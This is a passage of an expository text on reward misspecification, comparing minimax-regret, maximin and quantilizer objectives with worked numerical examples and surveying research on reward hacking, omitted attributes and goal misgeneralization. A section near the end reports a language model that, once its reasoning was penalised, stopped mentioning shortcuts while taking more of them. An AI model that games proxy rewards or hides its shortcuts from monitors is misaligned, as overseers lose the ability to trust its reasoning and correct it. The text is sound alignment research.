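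The adversary picks a competing answer i and changes the rewards to make the model regret not giving it. Adding δ to the reward for answer i raises the competitor's value by δ, but it also raises the model's own value by δπᵢ. The gap therefore grows by δ(1 − πᵢ), and no other way of spending the budget widens it more. The maximum regret is

max over i of [r̂ᵢ − Σ πⱼr̂ⱼ + δ(1 − πᵢ)]

So the adversary targets the answer with the largest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ, which has a high proxy reward but which the model rarely gives. Under maximin, the adversary would instead subtract δ from the reward for the model's most likely answer.

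Suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the adversary's budget is 2. If the model always gives the first answer, the adversary raises the second from 2 to 4, for a regret of 1. The model can reduce this regret by giving the first answer with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. If the adversary then raises the first answer to 5, the model's expected reward is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.25. If it raises the second to 4, the expected reward is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25. The regret is 0.75 in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case regret the model can achieve.

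Wang and colleagues call the general solution water-filling. It sets a threshold t and gives each answer other than the best a probability of (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ if its reward is above t and 0 otherwise. The best answer gets the remaining probability. Here t is 1.5, so the second answer gets (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25. A larger budget lowers the threshold, so more answers get a nonzero probability.

Under maximin, the model maximises Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ · max πᵢ. Always giving the first answer scores 3 − 2 = 1, the 75/25 mixture scores 2.75 − 1.5 = 1.25, and an even split between the first two answers scores 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, the highest possible score. The table shows how the budget affects the two rules.

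| Budget δ | Probabilities under minimax regret | Probabilities under maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 4 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Maximin uses the proxy to choose which answers to include and then treats them all alike, whereas minimax regret still favours those the proxy rates higher.

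### From the formula to a training bonus

A language model has far too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues implement the solution by changing the reward. Differentiating the regret shows that the model should train on the proxy reward plus a bonus of δ for the answer the adversary would target. In the example, if the model always gives the first answer, the rewards are 3 for the first and 2 + 2 = 4 for the second, so training would shift the model toward the second. Once the second answer's probability passes 0.25, the bonus moves to the first.

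The targeted answer may not be among the few that the model happens to sample. Wang and colleagues therefore spread the bonus across answers:

bonusᵢ = δ · exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((r̂ⱼ − δπⱼ)/τ)

A smaller temperature τ gives more of the bonus to the single most threatening answer. The program estimates the sum from 16 sampled answers per prompt, reweighted to correct for how likely the model was to produce each one. It also increases δ as the model drifts from its starting point, because the proxy is less reliable for answers unlike those it was trained on.

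The rest of the training is unchanged from GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A real model's parameters affect its answers to every prompt at once, so the method can only approximate the water-filling solution.

### What the experiment found

Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each method. A small reward model served as the proxy, and a separate, larger one scored the answers to held-out prompts in place of human judges. The table gives each method's best held-out score during training, as an improvement over the starting model. PPO is an older standard algorithm that, like GRPO, has no protection against errors in the proxy.

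| Method | Peak held-out reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Minimax regret, bonus for one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Maximin | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Maximin did worse than no protection. The simpler version of minimax regret beat maximin but not GRPO, so the full version's lead over GRPO depends on the refinements to the bonus and the budget. Both ensembles also did worse than GRPO. But their five members were small models of other designs, so the result reflects the quality of those models as well as the method of combining them.

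Wang and colleagues used the larger reward model to label the 20,000 pairs of answers on which they fine-tuned the proxy, and to tune the method's settings. It was therefore not an independent judge, even though they never trained the policy on its scores. A designer without such a model would not know when training had reached its peak. The peaks are single numbers without error bars, and the lead of 0.16 over GRPO comes from one small model on one set of prompts.

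The advantage also varied with how often the proxy agreed with the larger model about which of two answers was better. In the main experiment, they agreed 85.7% of the time. With a proxy that agreed 95.2% of the time, all the methods performed similarly. With one that agreed only 73.6% of the time, the methods differed more in how far they over-optimised it.

### When regret beats value

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all the answers correctly, even if its numbers are wrong, the minimax-regret policy has at least as high a true value as the maximin policy with the same budget. In the example, if the true rewards are 3, 2 and 0, minimax regret earns 2.75 on average and maximin earns 2.5.

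But a designer who knew the ranking was correct would have no reason to hedge, since always giving the top answer would earn 3. The theorem shows that minimax regret gives up less value than maximin when protection is unnecessary. It doesn't explain the experiment very well, because the methods' results were closest when the proxy's ranking was nearly right.

When the ranking is wrong, maximin can earn more than minimax regret. If the true rewards are 2, 3 and 0, which is within the budget, minimax regret earns 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25, while maximin still earns 2.5. The regret under minimax regret is 0.75, which is within its guarantee.

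The difference is larger when the proxy badly overrates an answer. Suppose a fourth answer has a proxy reward of 6 but is worth −10 to the designer. With a budget of 2, the model always gives this answer under both rules, because an error of 16 is far outside the set. Raising the budget to 16 brings the true reward into the set, but the model still gives the bad answer 45% of the time under minimax regret and 25% under maximin. The average true value is about −3.3 for minimax regret and −1.25 for maximin.

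This set has the opposite weakness to the set Liu and colleagues use. It limits the proxy's error on every answer, including strange ones, so a strange answer with a high proxy reward can still look attractive. A penalty for leaving the reference policy would make the model avoid that answer if the reference policy rarely or never gave it, but also avoid good answers that were equally rare.

Wang and colleagues also compare the two rules without assuming a correct ranking. Their bound for maximin grows with how heavily the best policy relies on answers that the reward model's training data rarely covered. Their bound for minimax regret depends on how much this reliance differs between that policy and its plausible competitors, so any reliance they share cancels out. This helps when the competing policies are similar, but the bound can be looser than the maximin bound when they rely on different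 rare answers.

A small regret also doesn't mean that the outcome is acceptable. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out, comparing a policy with the best available one doesn't show whether its results are beneficial or harmful. A designer who needs to keep the outcome above some minimum therefore has to check the worst-case value, even if she chooses the policy by its regret.

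## What happens to the things the designer left out

Hedging over a list of utilities does not protect against a loss that all of them leave out. Suppose the delivery robot finds a fourth route, through a greenhouse, which is quick and spares the lawn but breaks glass worth 100 to the designer. She never thought about the glass, so neither of her two utilities includes it.

| Route | Value if only speed matters | Value if the lawn matters too | Value if speed and glass matter |
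|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gravel path | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Road | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Greenhouse | 11 | 9 | −89 |

The designer's uncertainty set contains only the first two columns. The greenhouse is the best route in both, so it dominates the others, and she picks it under expected value, maximin and minimax regret. Its worst-case regret over her set is 0. If she actually cares about speed and glass, her regret is 99, because crossing the lawn would have given her 10 instead of −89.

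Her other tools don't help either. Regan and Boutilier's program stops querying her once the regret is acceptable, and here the regret is already zero. Every weighted average of her two utilities also sends the robot through the greenhouse. Leaving out the glass did no harm when the robot could manage only the original three routes, but it began to matter when the robot became able to do more.

### Once she names the glass

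Suppose someone mentions the glass and she adds the third column to her set. The regrets are now as follows.

| Route | Only speed matters | The lawn matters too | Speed and glass matter | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gravel path | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Road | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Greenhouse | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

Without randomising, the robot's best choice is the path, with a largest regret of 5. If it may randomise, it takes the path 79.2% of the time, the lawn 19.8% and the greenhouse 1%, for a largest expected regret of 4.16. It therefore still breaks the glass about once in a hundred deliveries, and gains almost nothing from this, since the old mixture of 80% path and 20% lawn has a largest expected regret of 4.2.

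The greenhouse route stays in the mixture because minimax regret limits the average loss, and a 1% chance of losing 99 adds only about 1 to that average. If the glass were worth 1,000, the robot would break it a tenth as often. Under maximin, the robot would never break it, because the path is worth 6 under all three utilities and any mixture that includes another route is worth less than 6 under at least one of them. A designer who considers any chance of broken glass unacceptable should therefore forbid the greenhouse route or use maximin.

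She can also get the path by writing a reward that puts a weight of 0.5 on "only speed matters", 0.45 on "the lawn matters too" and 0.05 on "speed and glass matter". The path then scores 6, the road 5.8, the lawn 5.5 and the greenhouse 5.1. The glass is worth so much that a small weight is enough. If she keeps 0.45 on the lawn utility, the greenhouse scores lower than the path once the weight on the glass utility exceeds 0.041.

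Her list also doesn't have to contain her exact utility. She may care about speed, the lawn and the glass together, a combination she hasn't listed. The road is then worth 8, the path 6 and the greenhouse −91, so her regret from taking the path is only 2. She does need at least one utility on the list that includes the glass.

### How much an omission can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study how bad the outcome can get for the designer when a reward leaves something out. In their model, the designer cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot cannot raise them all indefinitely. The proxy reward depends on only some of the attributes. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible, and the designer can't control how.

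One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The designers value the sum of the four, and the sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. The designers' proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 5, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. The system can raise the proxy by moving to 5, 5, 5 and 5, which also raises the true total to 20. But the proxy is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the true total is only 14.1. The designers would see real improvement at first and then a decline, while the proxy rose throughout.

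If the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

That may or may not be a disaster. A flower bed can only be ruined once, so its loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the designer's utility below any level you care to name if two conditions hold:

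- for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded region, so changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad
- at least one missing attribute can fall low enough

To see what the first condition excludes, suppose the robot gains one unit of speed for each unit of care it takes from the garden. Let x be the level of speed and y the level of garden care, both starting at 0. If the designer's utility is x + y, the trade never hurts her, and the feasible states at least as good as the start extend indefinitely toward more speed and less care. If her utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), each extra unit of speed helps her less, and unlimited speed could add at most 1, while each further loss of care hurts her more. Her utility starts at −2 and falls to −3.1 after one unit is traded, −20 after three and −148 after five.

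The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general. If it fails, the robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while the designer's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The theorem also applies to hedged objectives. Suppose the designer has a finite list of candidate utilities, all of which increase with speed and the condition of the lawn and ignore the glass. The lowest candidate value at each state has the same properties, so it is also an incomplete proxy. So is an average of the candidates, and so is the negative of the largest regret if each candidate has a finite best value. Hedging changes which incomplete objective the robot pursues, but the robot can still sacrifice the glass without limit.

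### Two remedies and what the designer must know

One remedy is for the robot to keep every missing attribute at its starting level. The proxy can then be the designer's true utility with those attributes held fixed, so any gain under the proxy is an equal gain for her. Zhang and colleagues' robot similarly avoids changing features until it has permission. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone. The robot also loses any benefit that depends on changing one of them.

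The other remedy is for the designer to check on the robot at regular intervals, when she can change the proxy or switch the robot off. This is not enough by itself if she plans for the worst case, because a robot that raises advertising revenue by a tiny amount while destroying a huge amount of diversity is still improving its proxy. The maximin solution is therefore to switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero.

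Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers a missing attribute only to free up the shared resource for attributes in the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained by devoting a little more of that resource to it. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, a small enough improvement in the proxy also improves the true utility.

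In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. Revenue starts at 1, engagement at 5 and the other two attributes at 6, which gives sensitivities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.083, so the designers' proxy is right at first. As revenue and engagement rise, their sensitivity falls, and the designers must revise the proxy or stop the robot before it goes too far. How often they need to check depends on how fast the robot changes the world.

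When the remedies are combined, the designer puts only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy at each check, and the robot holds everything else constant. Under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and the constraint, this process converges to the best possible outcome.

But to choose the proxy this way, the designer has to know how much she cares about the attributes she is leaving out. The recommender's designers might have a rough idea of how the community is doing. Alice had never thought of lava when she wrote her robot's reward, so she could not have compared its sensitivity with that of other attributes.

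### Sets broad enough to cover anything

A designer who can't name what she left out could still allow for it by assuming that any route may carry a hidden loss. Suppose she keeps her original two utilities but lets each of the four routes also carry an unknown loss between 0 and 100. The resulting set of utilities includes the truth about the greenhouse.

The set doesn't help the robot avoid the greenhouse, the dangerous route, because it treats all the routes alike. Under maximin, the adversary subtracts 100 from every route, which leaves their order unchanged, so the robot still chooses the greenhouse. Under minimax regret, the greenhouse has the lowest maximum regret of any single route, at 99, compared with 105 for the path. If the robot may randomise, it takes each route about a quarter of the time, including the greenhouse on 26% of deliveries.

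Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove a general version of this, a no-free-lunch theorem, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent observes a reward that may differ from the true one in some states, as the delivery robot's does in the greenhouse. If the true reward could be anything regardless of what the agent observes, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

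If rewards are scaled from 0 to 1, then for every possible reward r, the opposite reward 1 − r is also possible. A policy that does well under r does badly under 1 − r. Its regrets under the two add up to the difference between the best and worst values attainable under r, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. With two routes and no other information, the robot can therefore do no better than toss a coin.

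Any useful protection therefore needs an assumption that connects the true utility to something the designer can observe. Liu and colleagues' agent and the cautious robot in Lavaland both rely on the assumption that familiar behaviour is safer than unfamiliar, so they miss good options that are unfamiliar.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine when an incomplete proxy is safe however hard the robot optimises it. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises its value while lowering the true value. They prove that, when the robot may use any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward or if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that all policies score the same under it.

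This follows because value is linear in the occupancy measure. For each reward, value rises fastest when the occupancy measure changes in one particular direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ at all, some change raises proxy value while lowering true value.

For example, suppose the true values of the lawn, path and road are 10, 6 and 4, and a proxy scores them 10, 5 and 4. The proxy ranks the three routes correctly. But a mixture that crosses the lawn a quarter of the time and follows the road otherwise is worth 5.5 under both rewards, so it ranks above the path under the proxy and below it under the true utility.

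If the robot can choose only among the three unrandomised routes, the proxy is unhackable. A designer can therefore get this kind of safety by limiting the robot to a short menu of policies, but the robot then can't use any policy that isn't on the menu. She must also know that the proxy ranks the whole menu correctly, and she can't check this for a loss she hasn't thought of. For example, if the greenhouse route is on the menu, a proxy that ignores the glass ranks that route first.

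A hackable proxy won't always lead to harm, but the designer can't rely on the proxy alone to prevent it.

### Optimising less

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which limit how hard an agent optimises, for cases where a utility function does not cover everything its operators care about. The abstract of her paper, reproduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

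A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution of actions, such as what human couriers do. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to each action's probability under the reference. At q = 1 it imitates the reference. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under the reference.

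The guarantee comes from simple arithmetic. Keeping only the top 10% makes an action at most ten times as likely as before, so the average loss from anything the proxy leaves out can grow at most tenfold. In general, if the omissions are purely losses and cost the designer k on average under the reference, then

expected true value ≥ expected proxy value − k/q

Suppose couriers cross the lawn on 20% of deliveries, take the path on 40%, take the road on 39.9% and go through the greenhouse on 0.1%, perhaps by mistake. The proxy counts only speed, but the designer cares about both speed and avoiding broken glass. The couriers' average loss from broken glass is 0.1.

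| Fraction kept, q | Deliveries through the greenhouse | Average proxy value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 1% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 11 | −89 |

At q = 10% the robot does much better than the couriers. Lowering q further barely raises the proxy value but ruins the true one, and a designer who watches only the proxy will see no warning. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, criticises quantilization because a designer can keep increasing apparent performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where a trusted reference distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error.

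The same overview points out that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. If the couriers could write a new delivery program, the limit might not apply to what that program did.

The limit should also apply to a whole run rather than to each step. If the robot keeps only the top 10% of actions at each step, it can make a harmful sequence of two actions a hundred times as likely as before, and a harmful sequence of six a million times as likely.

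### When the reference is good only on average

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a quantilizer is a maximin strategy over an uncertainty set containing every hidden reward whose average under the demonstrations is at least −k. The designer therefore doesn't have to name a harm, such as breaking a glass, as long as the demonstrators seldom cause it.

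Carey also shows that the approach with the best guarantee depends on which hidden rewards are possible. If hidden rewards have an upper limit, a quantilizer with a suitable q gives the best guarantee. If they have a lower limit but no upper one, either full optimisation or pure imitation gives a better guarantee than anything in between. If they have neither, only pure imitation gives any guarantee.

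The upper limit matters because a hidden benefit in one place can mask a hidden cost elsewhere. Suppose the designer cares about the lawn as well as the glass. Compared with the speed proxy, crossing the lawn has a hidden cost of 10 and taking the road has a hidden benefit of 4. These partly cancel in the couriers' average, leaving a hidden loss of only 0.5, so the demonstrations look nearly adequate. But the 10% quantilizer crosses the lawn on 99% of deliveries, so its average true value is −0.9, compared with 5.5 for the couriers.

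She can fix this by hedging the proxy, with weights of 0.55 on "only speed matters" and 0.45 on "the lawn matters too". The greenhouse still scores highest, but the path comes second. The 10% quantilizer now takes the path on 99% of deliveries and the greenhouse on 1%. The table gives each policy's regret under four utilities, of which her list contains only the first two.

| Policy | Speed | Speed and lawn | Speed and glass | Speed, lawn and glass |
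|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret over her list (always greenhouse) | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Quantilizer with the speed proxy | 1.0 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Quantilizer with the hedged proxy | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The weighting accounts for her known doubt about the lawn, and the couriers' behaviour protects the glass, which she can't name as a concern. This protection can leave her with a regret of up to 5 even if the glass turns out not to matter. It also depends on the couriers rarely going through the greenhouse. If they did so on 5% of deliveries, the quantilizer would do so on half of its own.

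Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks, each with a proxy reward that can be gamed. In one, a simulated one-legged robot should hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In another, a car in a valley should reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In the third, a pinball player should score well without trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the proxy does not penalize. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations for each task.

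The agents trained to maximise the proxy gamed it and got low true rewards in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The strictest quantilizer (q = 1%) did substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, and that guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, so copying errors may explain the gap.

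Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilization to an agent that has no demonstrations and only observes rewards. The agent finds the N states whose observed reward is at least δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks one at random to stay in. If at most m of these states have a corrupted reward, the agent's average true reward is at least δ(1 − m/N). With 1,000 states that score 0.8 or more and at most ten corrupted ones, this lower bound is about 0.79. A maximiser would choose the state with the highest observed reward, which could easily be one of the ten. The quantilizing agent may give up much observed reward, and the method depends on good states being plentiful and corrupted ones rare.

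### Penalising only what is visible

Designers often discover an omission by seeing its effects, and then penalise what they see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google where this went wrong. Developers training a language model penalised it for taking shortcuts, and accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning it wrote out before answering as well.

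Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

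When the developers hid the reasoning from the penalty in a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but it is less clear whether the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the penalty covered mentions of shortcuts but left out shortcuts the model took without mentioning them. Hedging over the size of the penalty would not have helped, because a model can avoid a penalty of any size by not mentioning its shortcuts. The penalty also removed some of the evidence the developers could have used to notice the problem. A designer who relies on regular checks to correct her proxy needs to be careful not to train the agent to hide what she is checking.

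### Minimax regret over training environments

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses minimax regret to address unrepresentative training environments rather than omissions from the reward, which it assumes is correct. In its example, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to run to the corner does well in training but fails when the cheese is somewhere else.

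Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy of always running to the corner then lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.001. Training never finds an exact optimum, so if it stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it may well stop at this policy. After deployment, the cheese might never be in the corner, and the mouse could earn nothing.

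Minimax regret replaces the fixed mix of mazes with an adversary that picks the mazes where the mouse loses the most compared with the best policy. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps picking mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum loses at most ε on average under any distribution of mazes from the same collection. This holds because a mouse that can see the whole maze could, in principle, act optimally in all of them. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, so a policy within ε of it can't lose more than ε in any maze.

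In their gridworld experiments, the standard method of sampling environments from a fixed distribution led agents to pursue the wrong goal. Methods that search for high-regret environments did better, though they did not always find a minimax-regret policy and sometimes produced the same failure. Maximin can also fail if some mazes offer little reward to any policy.

All of this depends on the reward being trustworthy in the rare environments that the adversary selects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that a designer's reward may well be wrong there. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in those environments.

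The greenhouse example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose one training garden in a thousand has a greenhouse, and the reward counts both speed and glass. A robot that goes through every greenhouse loses only about 0.1 per delivery on average, and ordinary training could fail to correct such a small loss. An adversary that looks for gardens with high regret would find the ones with greenhouses, where the robot loses 99, and train it there until it stopped going through them.

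If the reward counts only speed, the same adversary makes things worse. A robot that crosses the lawn in every garden has a regret of 1 in gardens with a greenhouse and 0 in the others. The adversary would therefore keep sending it to those gardens until it learned to go through the greenhouse.
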